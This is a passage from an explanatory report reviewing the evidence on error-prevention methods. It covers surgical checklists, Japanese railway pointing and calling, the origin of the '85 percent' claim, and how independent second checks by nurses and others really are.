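All of this is weak evidence about slips, because complications such as pneumonia and infection have many causes, and a checklist can reduce them by making a hospital adopt a better procedure. At one of the eight hospitals in the 2009 study, spoken checks of the patient and site rose from 9.5 to 97.2 percent. The rate had been low because the check wasn't part of the staff's routine, not because they kept forgetting it.

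A fairer test of whether checklists prevent slips is a hospital where staff already intended to do every step but occasionally missed one. The high-income hospital that completed all six steps for 94.1 percent of its patients before the checklist comes close. Its rate afterward was 94.2 percent, and its rate for well-timed antibiotics fell from 98.1 to 96.9 percent. One hospital with so little room to improve can't prove that checklists fail to prevent slips, but Haynes and colleagues report no sign that the checklist reduced the few remaining omissions there.

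Wrong-side surgery is closer to a capture error. *Safer and faster*, a 2026 paper on a checklist for dental implants, cites an analysis that found a checklist could have prevented 21.1 percent of wrong-side errors. Some of the others may have started earlier, such as when someone entered the wrong side on a booking form. A team that checks the patient against that form will confirm the error, just as the factory lids followed whatever chart someone had loaded.

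It would be most useful to know how often a pause stops someone who was about to do the wrong thing, but none of the large checklist studies counted this. Adelman and colleagues could estimate this kind of error for hospital orders from the software's logs. There is no such log when a surgeon hears "left" and walks round to the other side of the table.

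## Pointing and calling: the procedure and why it might work

The five-second pause in Strasbourg drew on pointing and calling, a Japanese railway practice. It has the same purpose as a checklist, but workers can do it alone and without a list.

### The gesture step by step

The engineering society IEEE EMBS gives two examples from the driver's cab. When a speed limit begins in 500 metres, the driver points at the sign and says "Limit 65 Distance 500." On leaving a station, the driver points at the timetable and reads out the departure time to the second.

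MHLW, Japan's labour ministry, breaks the gesture into steps in a guide for care homes and similar workplaces. The worker looks at the target, stretches out the right arm, points with the index finger and says what they are checking. The worker then raises the hand to the ear and considers whether the target's state is really right. If it is, the worker swings the hand down toward the target and calls "Yoshi!" ("good"). The worker presses the button or turns the valve only after that.

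A driver can call "Yoshi!" without checking anything, just as a pilot can answer "set", because the word never changes. To call out a speed limit, however, the driver has to read it off the sign.

The guide allows quieter versions. Care home staff can't always shout and make large gestures in front of residents, so it suggests touching the object silently instead.

### From locomotive cabs to other industries

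The practice began on steam locomotives, where the driver and the fireman, who tended the boiler, both watched for signals and called out each signal's state to each other. If one misread a signal, the other could object. Crew manuals, such as the Kobe Railway Administration Bureau's *Locomotive Crew Manual* (1913), included these calls from the 1910s.

According to Nishiue's *Pointing and Calling*, crews added pointing to their calls in the late 1920s. Japanese National Railways did not require staff to point as they called out signals until 1970. Drivers now often work alone in the cab and make the same calls with nobody to answer them.

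Factories, building sites, power companies and warehouses in Japan took up the practice too, partly because it costs little. Railways in France, China and Indonesia have adopted versions of it.

Nishiue used to work on trains and at first thought the gestures were just for show. Soon after starting to work alone as a conductor, Nishiue gave the departure signal a minute early without first calling out the time. The driver noticed and did not leave. On a single-track line, the early start could have led to a collision. Nishiue reasonably took this as a lesson in why the call matters, but the call couldn't help once Nishiue had left it out, so preventing the early departure depended on the driver.

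### New York's striped boards

New York's subway introduced pointing in 1996, after one of its executives saw it on a trip to Japan, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Point it, call it, get it right*. Conductors had repeatedly opened doors while part of the train was still in the tunnel.

The conductor rides partway along the train and can't easily tell whether both ends are alongside the platform. Each platform therefore has a board with black and white stripes, placed so that it is opposite the conductor's window when the train has stopped in the right place. The conductor has to point at the board before opening the doors. (99% Invisible, a design podcast, notes that New York doesn't make them call out as well.)

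If the train stops two cars short, the conductor has no board outside the window to point at and is not allowed to open the doors. This makes the check harder to complete by mistake than most checklist items, such as "flaps set", which a pilot can say with the flaps in any position.

Toronto's subway began using a green triangle on the platform wall in the same way after guards opened doors on the wrong side of the train. That could be a capture error. Suppose the last eight platforms were on the left and the next is on the right. A guard who goes to the left side out of habit and looks for the triangle will see only the tunnel wall.

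Neither system is a forcing function, because the door controls work whether or not anyone points. A conductor could still forget to point, or point at a blank wall out of habit, and then press the button.

### Four explanations

The psychologist Haga, in *Effect of finger pointing on eye movement* (2007), listed four reasons why pointing and calling might prevent errors:

- Pointing directs attention to the target.
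- Using the eyes, ears, mouth and muscles together makes the check more reliable.
- Moving and speaking raise arousal, meaning how awake and alert the worker is.
- The gesture takes time, which delays a hasty response.

At the time, only the last of these had experimental support, from reaction times in one of Haga's earlier studies. So Haga tested part of the first, whether people who point are more likely to look directly at the target.

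Twenty students watched a screen showing a row of seven square frames. A triangle or square appeared for three-quarters of a second in one of the six outer frames, then another shape appeared in the middle frame. The students clicked a mouse if the two shapes matched. Half of them, chosen at random, pointed at every shape, while the rest kept still. The students were not allowed to speak, so the experiment tested pointing without calling.

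A camera tracked the participants' eyes. When they pointed, their gaze reached the frame with the first shape in 95.7 percent of trials, compared with 75.2 percent when they didn't. Their gaze also stayed there longer with pointing, for 0.45 seconds instead of 0.37. When it fell short, it stopped closer to the target than it did without pointing.

Yet the students who pointed didn't do the task any better. They were right 97 percent of the time, and the others 98 percent. Haga expected this, because anyone can tell a triangle from a square out of the corner of an eye, but did expect the students who pointed to notice more. In the last trial, the first shape was a triangle with a small gap at its tip. Three of the ten students who pointed noticed the gap, as did two of the ten who didn't point. Groups of ten are far too small to rule out a benefit, but most of the students who pointed missed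 the gap, much like the pilots who look at a lever without seeing its position.

The instructions may also explain part of the difference in gaze. Telling people to point at a shape more or less tells them to look at it, while the other group had no reason to look directly at a shape they could already recognize. A third group, told to look directly at each shape without pointing, would have shown how much pointing itself adds.

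### Five tests at the railway institute

Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute divided the possible benefits into five functions and designed a task to test each one. According to a 2010 newsletter from Japan's transport ministry, people did the same task with and without the gesture or call, and the order varied between people. *Human error prevention effect of point and call check* (Shigemori, Sato and colleagues, 2013) later reported five experiments on five such functions.

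| Function | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing focuses attention | 29 people counted scattered dots against the clock | More accurate with pointing |
| Calling helps memory | 48 people pressed a button for the colour of each signal, then had to say whether the last colour matched an earlier one | Better when the earlier signal was one back, worse when it was three back |
| Calling exposes errors | 118 people pressed a button for each black circle but had to hold back when a white one appeared | Fewer wrong presses with calling |
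| Pointing and calling keep people alert | About 20 people watched for a rare target for an hour | Fewer errors with a small gesture and moderate voice, more with a straight arm and loud voice |
| Pointing delays the response | 25 people picked the larger of two numbers, sometimes by value and sometimes by printed size | Fewer errors with pointing |

The task with the black and white circles is the closest to a capture error. A circle appeared every second and most were black, so pressing soon became routine. When a white circle appeared, people had to avoid pressing. Saying what the circle was before responding helped them hold back. However, this routine was only minutes old, whereas a driver's habits build up over years. It is also possible that calling helped only because it slowed people down.

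In the railway institute's last test, people attended to the task for one second before answering, without pointing, and their error rate was about the same as with pointing. This suggests that slowing down matters a lot, and that pointing may work mainly by making people wait. Software can also make people wait, as with the dialog box that hospital staff could not close for 2.5 seconds. But people in the test spent the second attending to the task, whereas someone waiting for a dialog box can think about something else.

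Pointing at dots while counting them directs a person's attention and also keeps their place. The result therefore doesn't show whether pointing helped people see the dots or remember which ones they had counted. *The Error Prevention Mechanisms of Pointing* (Masuda, Shigemori and colleagues, 2013) examined whether pointing works through the eyes, memory or both.

The alertness test suggests that a more vigorous gesture is not always better. The newsletter attributes the extra errors to fatigue from frequent checking. That is possible, but by its own description the signals came only once a minute, and with about 20 people the result could be due to chance. The newsletter ends by recommending a straight arm and a loud voice for work where people tend to drift off, even though these had made performance worse in the test.

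The institute built these tasks into training software because workers often do the gestures half-heartedly. A plausible reason, given in the newsletter, is that telling a red signal from a green one is easy and checks rarely turn up an error, so workers hardly ever see the method succeed. Shigemori, Sato and Masuda (2012), in *Experience-based PC Learning System for Human Error Prevention by Point-and-Call Checks*, found that conductors and drivers were more convinced of the method's value after using the software. However, the study measured belief, and a driver who believes in the method can still stop looking after many green signals.

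### Saying the rule aloud

Shinohara and colleagues tested a more specific idea about calling that builds on Norman and Shallice's two levels of control. Other psychologists had found that people are worse at switching between tasks when they have to keep repeating an irrelevant word. This suggests that people use inner speech to recall which task comes next, and that the irrelevant word interferes with it. If so, saying the relevant word aloud might help them switch.

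Twenty people saw pairs of digits and made a two-way decision about each pair, using one of three rules. A cue just before each pair indicated which rule applied. In some sessions the rule stayed the same throughout, and in others it could change from one pair to the next. People did the task both with and without pointing at the cue and calling it out.

When the rule kept changing, people responded faster to the digits if they had pointed and called, but their accuracy did not change. Some popular accounts nevertheless cite this study as evidence that pointing and calling reduces errors. Errors could not have fallen much, since people got only 199 of 7,992 responses wrong, or 2.5 percent.

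Shinohara and colleagues conclude that pointing and calling helps the supervisory system retrieve the right rule, and the faster responses fit that explanation. But the gesture also affected how long people prepared before they saw the digits, and any extra preparation could have made them faster even if pointing and calling did nothing else.

People did not find the task more demanding with the gesture. But the researchers warn that in a control room with many signals, workers who have to point at every one may become tired or rushed, and make more errors as a result.

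### Remembering an instruction

In factories and power plants, workers also point and call when they read an instruction, some time before they carry it out. Takahashi and Haga (2003) tested whether this helps people remember the instruction. Sixteen students had four seconds to memorize a machine's name, its model number and a four-digit setting, such as "1A motor, 1954 revolutions per minute". In half the trials, they pointed at the text and read it aloud. After a distracting task that lasted 1 or 30 seconds, they had to pick the machine out of 16 that differed only in model number, and type in the setting.

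After pointing and calling, the students made fewer errors in the settings but were no better at choosing the right machine. This matters for capture errors, because a worker who turns to machine 1B out of habit when the instruction names another has chosen the wrong machine. However, the students had pointed at the instruction, not the machine. Pointing at machine 1B and reading "1B" off its label just before touching it might have worked better, but the experiment didn't include that step.

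Some students also felt that pointing and calling interfered with memorizing, which agrees with the railway institute's finding that calling made it harder to remember a signal from three steps back. Another possible improvement is to act out each instruction while pointing and calling. In an experiment by Watanabe and colleagues (2005), people remembered a series of instructions better when they did this than when they only pointed and called.

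The memory benefit doesn't always appear. In an undergraduate thesis at Osaka University, Kajita had people compare items under time pressure and found that pointing and calling reduced errors but did not improve memory. The task included finding the items, which pointing makes easier, so Kajita changed it for a second experiment. In that experiment, people responded faster under time pressure, possibly by shortening each part of the gesture. If pointing and calling prevents errors by delaying the response, workers who rush the gesture lose that protection when hasty responses are most likely.

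### Blood flow in the brain

IEEE EMBS describes a study in which researchers looked for signs of arousal in the brain. Four men and one woman used a driving simulator while sensors on their foreheads estimated brain activity from blood oxygen. When a traffic signal came into view, they read it silently, called it out, pointed at it, or did both. Activity in the frontal lobe, which the researchers associate with attention, rose most when participants both pointed and called.

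Five people is a very small sample, and more brain activity doesn't necessarily mean more attention to the signal. Speaking and lifting an arm also require brain activity, so pointing at something else and saying unrelated words might have produced a similar rise. The researchers didn't report whether anyone made fewer driving errors.

They also wanted a version for motorists, who should keep both hands on the wheel. In a second experiment, again with four men and one woman, participants looked at traffic signs on a screen and either pointed and called or only imagined doing so. Frontal activity rose about equally in both cases, but activity in the visual area rose much more with the real gesture. The researchers think the imagined version shows promise, but they leave open whether either version prevents errors on the road. An imagined gesture would be easier to skip, because nobody else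 could see whether the driver had done it.

### At the branch point

Directing attention to a target prevents a capture error only if the target looks different when the habit has taken over. A striped board and a flap lever do, but a green traffic light looks the same on a Saturday as on a Monday. The Saturday driver from the beginning of this report could point at the light at the junction, correctly call "green", and still drive straight on to the office.

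Increased arousal doesn't help much here either. It may help a driver who is half asleep after four hours on an empty line, but someone absorbed in a phone call is already awake and is attending to the wrong thing.

Delay is more promising, because a second's pause gives the supervisory system a chance to support the less familiar action. The pause helps only if it comes before the turn and the driver uses it to think about the route.

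Calling could supply that thought if the words name the intended action. Saying "Left, to the shop" would strengthen the left turn in the way Norman and Shallice describe, and going straight on would then contradict what the driver had just said. But the driver would already have to remember the shop in order to say this.

Railways avoid relying on the driver's memory by writing the intention down and tying the call to an event that happens anyway. Suppose a driver who usually runs express trains has a stopping train today. If the rule is to point at the timetable and read out the next stop after every departure, the driver doesn't have to remember that today is different. The timetable lists the small station that the express would pass, and the driver says its name a few minutes before having to brake for it.

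The driver can forget again within a few minutes, and could also forget to make the call. According to a pamphlet for the railway institute's training software, careful pointing and calling is no protection if workers forget the check itself. The institute's remedy is "calling ahead", in which the worker starts saying the coming task aloud before it is due. The software teaches a repeated form of this. Repeating the call should keep the intention active until the train reaches the station, but it also leaves the driver with less attention for everything else on the way.

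## Pointing and calling: the error reductions measured

The figure often quoted in popular accounts, that pointing and calling reduces workplace errors by up to 85 percent, comes from a laboratory experiment in which people pressed buttons to match coloured circles on a screen. The result is real, but it is much weaker evidence about railways and hospitals than the people who quote it seem to think.

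### Where the 85 percent comes from

An article by Allan Richarz spread the phrase "reduces workplace errors by up to 85 percent". Isegoria's blog post *Why Japan's Rail Workers Can't Stop Pointing at Things* (2017) quotes it, as does 99% Invisible, which attributes the number only to "studies". IEEE EMBS describes 1994 research at the Railway Technical Research Institute in which people made 2.38 errors per 100 actions when they took no precautions and 0.38 when they pointed and called.

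The MHLW care-home guide has a chart with all four results, credited to the same institute and year. The errors in the chart are wrong button presses.

| What people did before pressing | Wrong presses per 100 | Share of errors remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.38 | 100% |
| Called | 1.0 | 42% |
| Pointed | 0.75 | 32% |
| Pointed and called | 0.38 | 16% |

Errors fell from 2.38 to 0.38 with pointing and calling, a drop of 84 percent, to about one-sixth as many. IEEE EMBS rounds this to "almost 85 percent", and Nishiue reasonably describes it as a fall to one-sixth in "confirmation operations".

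Other versions depart further from the experiment. NAIT's *Researchers recognized for study on method to reduce health-care mistakes* (2025), a news item from a Canadian polytechnic, describes an 85 percent reduction in errors in Japanese rail operations, but no one in the experiment was operating a railway.

### The button experiments

The earliest known experiment on pointing and calling is a preliminary study that Kiyomiya, Ikeda and Tomita published in a journal of railway labour science in 1965. According to Shinohara and colleagues' summary, participants saw one of five visual signals at a time, in random order, and responded to each. Before responding, they pointed and called, only pointed, only called out the signal's state, or did neither. Pointing and calling significantly reduced errors.

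Haga, Akatsuka and Shiroto based a new experiment on this one and reported it in *Laboratory experiment for verifying the effectiveness of "finger-pointing and call"* (1996). Haga described the new experiment again in *How can psychology contribute to safety?* (2017). Coloured circles appeared on a screen in random order, and people pressed the button of the matching colour as quickly and accurately as they could. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the four conditions in the table. The group that pointed and called made significantly fewer errors than the others.

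The experiment in Haga 1996 is almost certainly the "1994 study". The conditions and errors are the same, and Haga had worked at the national railway's research institute. A two-year gap between an experiment and its publication in a journal is ordinary, and a 2003 paper by Takahashi and Haga gives the date as 1995 in the text and 1996 in the reference list. But this is an inference, because the ministry's chart lists no authors and Haga's later account shows the error rates only in a graph. Treating "the 1994 study" and "Haga 1996" as separate evidence probably counts one experiment twice.

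IEEE EMBS also reports that calling alone and pointing alone each reduced errors significantly, but this is wrong about calling. According to Haga, the group that only called did not differ significantly from the group that did nothing, even though its error rate was less than half as high (one wrong press in 100, compared with one in 42). Errors were rare in both groups, so a few unusually careless people in one group could account for the difference. Calling may well help, but this experiment couldn't establish it.

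The figures also don't suggest that pointing and calling strengthen each other. If the two worked independently, calling would leave 42 percent of the errors and pointing would leave 32 percent of those, or about 13 percent of the original total. The actual figure was 16 percent, which is close to that estimate and still lower than with either method alone.

The response times are harder to interpret. Haga reported in 2017 that they did not differ significantly between the groups, which is surprising because pointing and naming a colour both take time. In 2007, Haga had cited response times from the same paper as some support for the idea that the gesture works by delaying hasty responses. That remark may have been about the paper's second experiment, or the timing may have left out the gesture itself. The button task is weak evidence for delay as the explanation, and the railway institute's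 later test with a one-second pause is better evidence.

### When the wrong signal sets off the response

In the first experiment, the colours came in random order, so nobody had more practice with one button than with another and no habit could take over.

The second experiment in the 1996 paper examined errors closer to capture errors, in which an improper visual signal triggers the response. Shinohara and colleagues report that pointing and calling significantly reduced these errors too, but they don't say by how much, so the 84 percent figure shouldn't be applied here.

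A train driver could make this error while waiting at a platform with a hand on the controls, ready to go. The signal for the next track turns green, and the driver starts the train in response to the wrong light. If the driver first had to point at the signal for this track and name its colour, the driver would say "red", and starting the train would then contradict that.

In a capture error, the readiness to act comes from years of practice rather than a short laboratory session. Pointing and calling may plausibly work against this stronger habit too, but that habit could also be harder to interrupt.

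### Similar drug names

Japanese health workers point at drug labels and prescriptions when they prepare medicines, partly to avoid confusing drugs with similar names. *Does Finger Pointing Toward Drug Names Prevent Confusion Between Similar Names* (Mitobe and Higuchi, 2016) tested whether this helps. Sixteen people looked at four drug names, with or without pointing at them, and decided as quickly and accurately as possible whether a target name was among them. The number of names that resembled the target varied.

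Pointing reduced errors only when exactly one similar name was present. People who pointed looked at each name more often and for longer, which fits Haga's finding that pointing brings the eyes to the target. Mitobe and Higuchi think the benefit appears mainly when errors are already fairly common. That's reasonable, but with 16 people and several conditions, a benefit in just one condition could also be due to chance.

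*Accuracy of Discriminating between Similar Drug Names by Nurses* describes a test in which nurses and students looked for a real drug name among five names invented to resemble it. The nurses made more errors than the students, and pointing did not help them.

The researchers attribute this to nurses knowing the real names too well. Someone who has read a name thousands of times may see it in a made-up name that differs by one character, especially when in a hurry. Pointing can bring the nurse's eyes to the label, but it doesn't make her read each character.

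The invented names exaggerate the problem, because a nurse on a real ward would usually know both drugs she might confuse. They may also have put the nurses at a disadvantage that the students didn't share. Still, the experiment tested pointing on the people it is supposed to protect, those with a strong professional expectation about what they will see.

### Speed limits that drivers forget

In both the button task and the drug-name task, people were told exactly when to respond, whereas a train driver often has to remember when to act without help. In the doctoral thesis *Research on the Prevention of Prospective Memory Errors in Train Drivers* (2023), Sato examined what happens when a driver forgets a planned action, such as slowing down for track work.

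A driver who knows a line well drives it as a sequence of steps. The driver might accelerate to 100 kilometres per hour after the station, slow to 80 at the second signal, speed up again after the curve, and start braking at the level crossing. Each step, along with the scenery, reminds the driver of the next. When engineers impose a temporary speed limit, the driver has to depart from the sequence at one point. If the driver forgets and goes through at the normal speed, that is a classic capture error.

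Sato cites an analysis of ten years of speeding cases at one railway company. Seventy percent happened in sections with a temporary speed limit, and forgotten intentions contributed to seventy percent of those, or about half of all cases (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). The analysis covers only one company, and someone had to judge from each report whether the driver forgot, but the share is large enough that forgetting would still be a common factor unless those judgments were badly wrong.

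The laboratory research that Sato reviews helps explain why. In simulated air traffic control, Loft and Remington found that the more often people handled ordinary planes in the usual way, the more often they did the same with planes that needed different treatment. In a later experiment, people made more of these errors when the exceptional planes were rarer. In an experiment by Einstein and colleagues, people who noticed a cue but had to wait just five seconds before acting on it forgot to act about a quarter of the time. A driver may likewise remember the temporary limit while stopped at the station, but forget it while accelerating and checking several signals before it is time to brake.

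Like the Saturday driver at the green light, a driver facing a temporary limit gets little help from ordinary pointing and calling unless they notice a sign for the limit and point at it.

Sato therefore developed calling ahead, the method used in the railway institute's training software. It draws on memory research and on commentary driving, a method from British railways. One version uses a repeated call, and another relies on mental imagery. Sato reports that calling ahead helped prevent forgetting in laboratory experiments with university students. Sato also tried it in a train simulator with working drivers, who have built up their routine over years.

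### Tripling the gestures in a drug factory

In *Correlation between "Pointing and Calling" method in manufacturing and degree of fatigue* (2020), Sudo and Kiyohara tested what happens when workers point and call more often. Thirty workers at a pharmaceutical factory in Fukushima already used the gesture when adding ingredients to a tank, reading gauges, and checking that nobody was in the way of a heavy lid. They worked as usual for ten days, took a five-day break, and then worked another ten days with three times as many gestures, the most the researchers thought the production line could handle.

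At the end of each day the workers rated how tired they were on a scale from 0 to 100. Mental fatigue rose from 45.3 to 49.2, eye fatigue from 43.0 to 45.9, and arm fatigue from 36.9 to 39.3. Fatigue in the mouth and feet did not change significantly.

These increases are small. The busier period always came second, and there was no comparison group, so the season or a harder fortnight could explain some of the difference. But the trial lasted only ten days, and a factory that adds a gesture after every incident will keep all of them for years.

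The study couldn't measure the effect on errors because there weren't any in either period. The factory normally records one or two accidents, five or six lesser incidents and about ten near misses a year. At that rate, one or two events would be expected in 20 working days, so having none is not surprising. Detecting even a halving of errors would have required years of data or far more workers.

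Sudo and Kiyohara say that earlier tests of pointing and calling all used screens or simulated work, and that theirs was the first in a real workplace. If they are right, the practice had been standard in Japanese industry for decades before anyone published a workplace trial of it.

Evidence from abroad is no better. Nishiue credits the New York subway's version with "noticeable success in reducing errors" but gives no figure for doors opened in the wrong place. Such a figure would be hard to interpret anyway, because the striped boards help conductors whether or not they point. At NAIT, the polytechnic in Canada, Violato and Cheung taught the method to paramedic students, who practised by folding origami together while announcing each step. NAIT reports that the students embraced it but gives no error rates. The exercise did address the risk that a colleague in a medical team may mistake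 a spoken intention for an order, which a driver alone in a cab doesn't face.

### How often workers do it

A laboratory participant with a researcher in the room points and calls nearly every time. In a 2016 survey by Kyoto University Hospital, 26 nursing units reported that most of their staff pointed and called, and only one reported that hardly anybody did. Among the clinical departments, 8 reported that most staff did and 17 that hardly anybody did. About half of the clinical departments didn't recommend it.

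These were the units' own reports, and direct observation can produce very different results. For a thesis at Osaka University, Hamaguchi watched a bridge repair site in Osaka from 9:30 to 3:00, except during lunch. The crew carried out 70 tasks that required pointing and calling, but Hamaguchi never saw them do it.

In questionnaires at sites in Osaka and Fukushima, every worker knew of pointing and calling, and about 70 percent had been trained in it. They rated their use of it at their current site 2.6 out of 5, which is low but well above none in 70. One crew on one site can't represent Japanese construction, but it shows how far actual use can fall below what workers report.

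Hamaguchi asked people why they left out the gesture. They cited embarrassment and bother less often than three other reasons: nobody else did it, they were in a hurry, or the job was short. The first reason is self-reinforcing, since each worker who doesn't point gives the others a reason not to. Being in a hurry is more dangerous, because that is when people are most likely to carry out a practised action without checking it.

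Hamaguchi then trained the workers and had their managers praise those who pointed and called and scold those who didn't. At the Osaka site, where Hamaguchi also visited and coached, workers were using the gesture in about 90 percent of cases six weeks after the training. About two weeks after the experiment ended, Hamaguchi watched from the pavement outside and saw them use it in about 60 percent of cases. That is a big improvement on zero, and the workers may not have known that anyone was watching. But the questionnaires showed no significant change in any group, and a second experiment, in which Hamaguchi praised foremen for praising their workers, didn't significantly affect use of the gesture either. Hamaguchi's presence on site may have had more effect than the praise.

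### From the button task to the cab and the ward

If pointing and calling removes 84 percent of errors whenever workers do it, and they do it 60 percent of the time, the final rate at the Osaka site, it would remove about half of all errors (0.84 × 0.6 = 0.50). This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that errors are no more likely in the situations where workers skip the gesture than in those where they do it. If they skip it mostly when rushed, the errors will be concentrated in the cases it doesn't cover.

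The 84 percent reduction is also unlikely to carry over to driving. People in the button task had to respond as fast as they could, and those who took no precautions pressed the wrong button once in 42 tries. Drivers misread signals far less often than that. Many of the errors in the experiment were probably hasty presses, which a driver with several seconds to look at a signal doesn't make. The errors that remain in a cab have other causes, such as forgetting a temporary limit or, as at Amagasaki, listening to the radio when it was time to brake. Pointing may help with some of these, but the button task doesn't show how many.

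The driver's task in the cab resembles the experiment in that a signal has a few possible states, the driver can see it clearly, and the right response depends directly on its colour. A worker reading a gauge or checking whether a valve is open does a similar task. Pointing and calling should work in these settings if it works anywhere, and I expect a real but smaller benefit than in the laboratory.

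Pointing and calling is less promising on a hospital ward. A nurse has to compare a label with a prescription, and both may contain long names that resemble others. Pointing at a packet and calling its name confirms what the drug is, but not that it is correct for the patient. The nurse would also need to point at the name on the wristband and the prescription, and a barcode scanner compares those more reliably unless staff have found a way to bypass it.

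Shinohara and colleagues suggest that the method suits habitual actions where accuracy matters more than speed, such as checking that every door and window is locked before leaving the house. That seems right, because people rarely remember whether they locked the door today or yesterday, and saying "back door locked" while pointing at the bolt makes today's check more distinctive. The method would be a poor choice in an emergency where a few seconds matter.

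### When the gesture becomes automatic

People repeat the gesture hundreds of times, so it can itself become routine. Kajita came closest to observing this in a second experiment, which split pointing and calling into three parts (pointing, calling, and turning to look at the text straight on) and recorded whether people did each one as the task went on.

Without time pressure, people got faster but left nothing out. Under time pressure, they kept pointing and calling, but later in the task they began to skip looking. Kajita suspects that they found looking tedious or skipped it on purpose to save time. If they skipped it on purpose, this was a shortcut rather than a slip, but either way they had dropped the part of the check that could detect an error.

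All this happened in a single laboratory session. A driver makes the gesture for a whole career, nearly always with the expected result, and so has far more opportunity to stop looking. As with pilots who reply without looking, other people can't easily tell whether the driver has looked or only made the gesture.

A supervisor can verify that an employee pointed and spoke, but not that the employee saw the signal, though IEEE EMBS lists easy verification of this as an advantage. Praising or scolding people for pointing, as Hamaguchi's managers did, or auditing them by counting gestures therefore encourages the pointing and may do nothing to make them look at the signal.

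A supervisor can learn more if the worker has to read out a value, such as the pressure on a gauge, because the supervisor can compare it with the gauge. Planted errors, which Dismukes and Berman suggested for pilots' simulator training, could work here too. Sudo and Kiyohara sensibly recommend that a factory that adds a new point to check should drop a less important one, so that the total doesn't keep growing.

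## Second checks and what makes them independent

A worker who points at a gauge without looking at it won't notice a wrong reading, but a colleague who checks the same gauge might. For the same reason, many hospitals require two nurses to check a dose of a risky drug before the patient gets it. How much the second nurse adds depends largely on whether the two tend to miss the same errors.

### The arithmetic of two checks

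Let p be the probability of a slip, and let m1 and m2 be the probabilities that the first and second checks miss it. If the misses are independent, the probability that a slip occurs and both checks miss it is p·m1·m2.

If p is the 2.38 percent error rate from the button experiment and both checks miss a fifth of the slips they see, the probability of an undetected slip is 0.0238 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.095 percent.

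That result requires independent checks. A check is independent if neither the error it is meant to catch nor another check's miss makes it likelier to fail. When misses do tend to coincide, the correlation r measures how strongly, and the probability that both checks miss a slip becomes

m1·m2 + r·√(m1(1−m1)·m2(1−m2))

The first term is the probability that both checks miss by coincidence, and the second is the extra overlap. If each check scores 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, the square root is the product of the two scores' standard deviations, and r is the extra overlap divided by that product. With r = 0.5, the probability that both checks miss is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, and 0.286 percent of actions end in an undetected slip.

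| Checks | Share of slips missed | Undetected slips per 100,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 476 |
| Two, r = 0 | 4% | 95 |
| Two, r = 0.5 | 12% | 286 |
| Two, r = 1 | 20% | 476 |

At r = 0.5, the second checker has a 60 percent chance of missing a slip that the first checker missed, instead of the 20 percent chance it would have if the checks were independent. Someone who multiplied the two miss rates would therefore expect 95 undetected slips and get three times as many.

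Nuclear safety analysts have long accounted for dependence between human actions. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, describe a standard method that assigns one of five levels of dependence to a pair of actions and adjusts the second action's failure probability to match.

### Why two people miss the same error

A second check can lose its independence when the second person knows the first person's answer. *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* (Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson, 2026) quotes a medication safety officer who contrasts a nurse who asks "can you check this morphine?" with one who asks "what is this?" A colleague who hears the first question expects to see morphine and may misread another drug's label as morphine. Researchers call such a check "primed". Pilots' challenge and response has a similar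 weakness, because one pilot hears the other's answer.

Two people can also share an expectation without communicating. Both pilots in the hot-weather takeoff fell back on flaps 1 out of habit, so hiding one pilot's answer from the other would not have helped. The same problem can arise when one AI model reviews another's work.

The third reason is that people put less effort into a task when someone else is doing it too, which psychologists call social loafing. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* reports an experiment in which people watched automated equipment for failures. Those who shared the job and expected no feedback on their own performance found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone, and even their combined result was no better than one person's. When they expected individual feedback, they worked about as hard as people on their own, and the team did better than a single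 person.

A good first checker may make this worse. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), 42 students searched images of circuit boards for defects, some alone and others after a robot had supposedly inspected the boards. The robot marked every defect in the first three rounds and missed five in the last. Students working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five, compared with 4.2 for students working alone. They still moved the viewing window over almost all of each board and took their time, so they seem to have paid less attention to what they were looking at.

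In the formula, loafing raises m2 for every slip, whether or not the first checker caught it, so a second check can add little even when r is close to zero.

### Hiding the first answer

In railway workshops, the second person to check something can often see the first person's result. When two people check that a bolt is tight, the second sees the first one's chalk mark, and many forms put the boxes for the two checks side by side. In *The effect of independent double check on prevention of human error*, Masuda, Nakamura and colleagues (2018) tested whether seeing the first result matters, separately from the number of people checking.

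Students searched screens of 160 Japanese characters for four target characters, with many lookalikes mixed in. Clicking on a character turned it red. For the second check, either the same student or a different one repeated the search, with the red marks either left on the screen or removed. Another group checked only once. The analysis covered 183 students.

All four kinds of double check left fewer missed targets than a single check. Of the four, one person checking twice with the marks still visible missed the most targets, more than two people who could see the marks or one person who couldn't. With the marks hidden, one person checking twice did about as well as two people.

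Students rechecking their own visible marks also finished the second search faster than students who checked only once, so they were probably less thorough. Masuda and colleagues couldn't tell whether the students tried less hard or the red marks drew their eyes away from the targets they had missed.

The finding that one person can replace two is useful where no second worker is available, but it may not apply to capture errors. In a search through hundreds of characters, people miss many targets because of where their eyes happened to land, and a second pass gives them another chance to spot those targets. But a worker who has loaded last month's chart out of habit will probably not notice the mistake on a second look either.

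In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) had 198 people spend 32 minutes identifying misrouted trains. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. People were also more accurate when they only had to match one piece of information against another than when they had to analyse and combine information. Interruptions were not associated with performance.

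### Nurses' double checks

Hospital double checks are rarely independent. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) describes a study in which observers followed 298 nurses at an Australian children's hospital through more than 5,100 doses. Hospital policy required an independent double check for nearly 70 percent of those doses. Nurses checked independently for about 1 percent of them and shared information during the check for 93 percent.

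The observers found no association between these required checks and fewer errors. They counted 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without a complete one, including departures from hospital procedure as well as wrong drugs and doses. Few doses went without a check, however, so a moderate benefit is still possible. For drugs where the check was optional, nurses who chose to do one made 29 errors per 100 doses, compared with 37 without one. They may have asked for help when they were unsure and paid more attention as a result, but they were also less likely to be multitasking, which could explain some of the difference.

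Unclear rules may be part of why nurses seldom check independently. Halligan and colleagues examined the policies of 82 English hospital trusts. All the trusts required double checks for some drugs and 63 percent required the check to be independent, but only 26 percent explained how to do the check or why independence matters.

The best test of independent checks is a 2026 trial by Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*. In a simulation with planted errors, 82 nurses gave drugs both alone and in pairs who checked independently, in random order.

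| Nurses | Errors found by one nurse | Errors found by an independent pair |
|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% |
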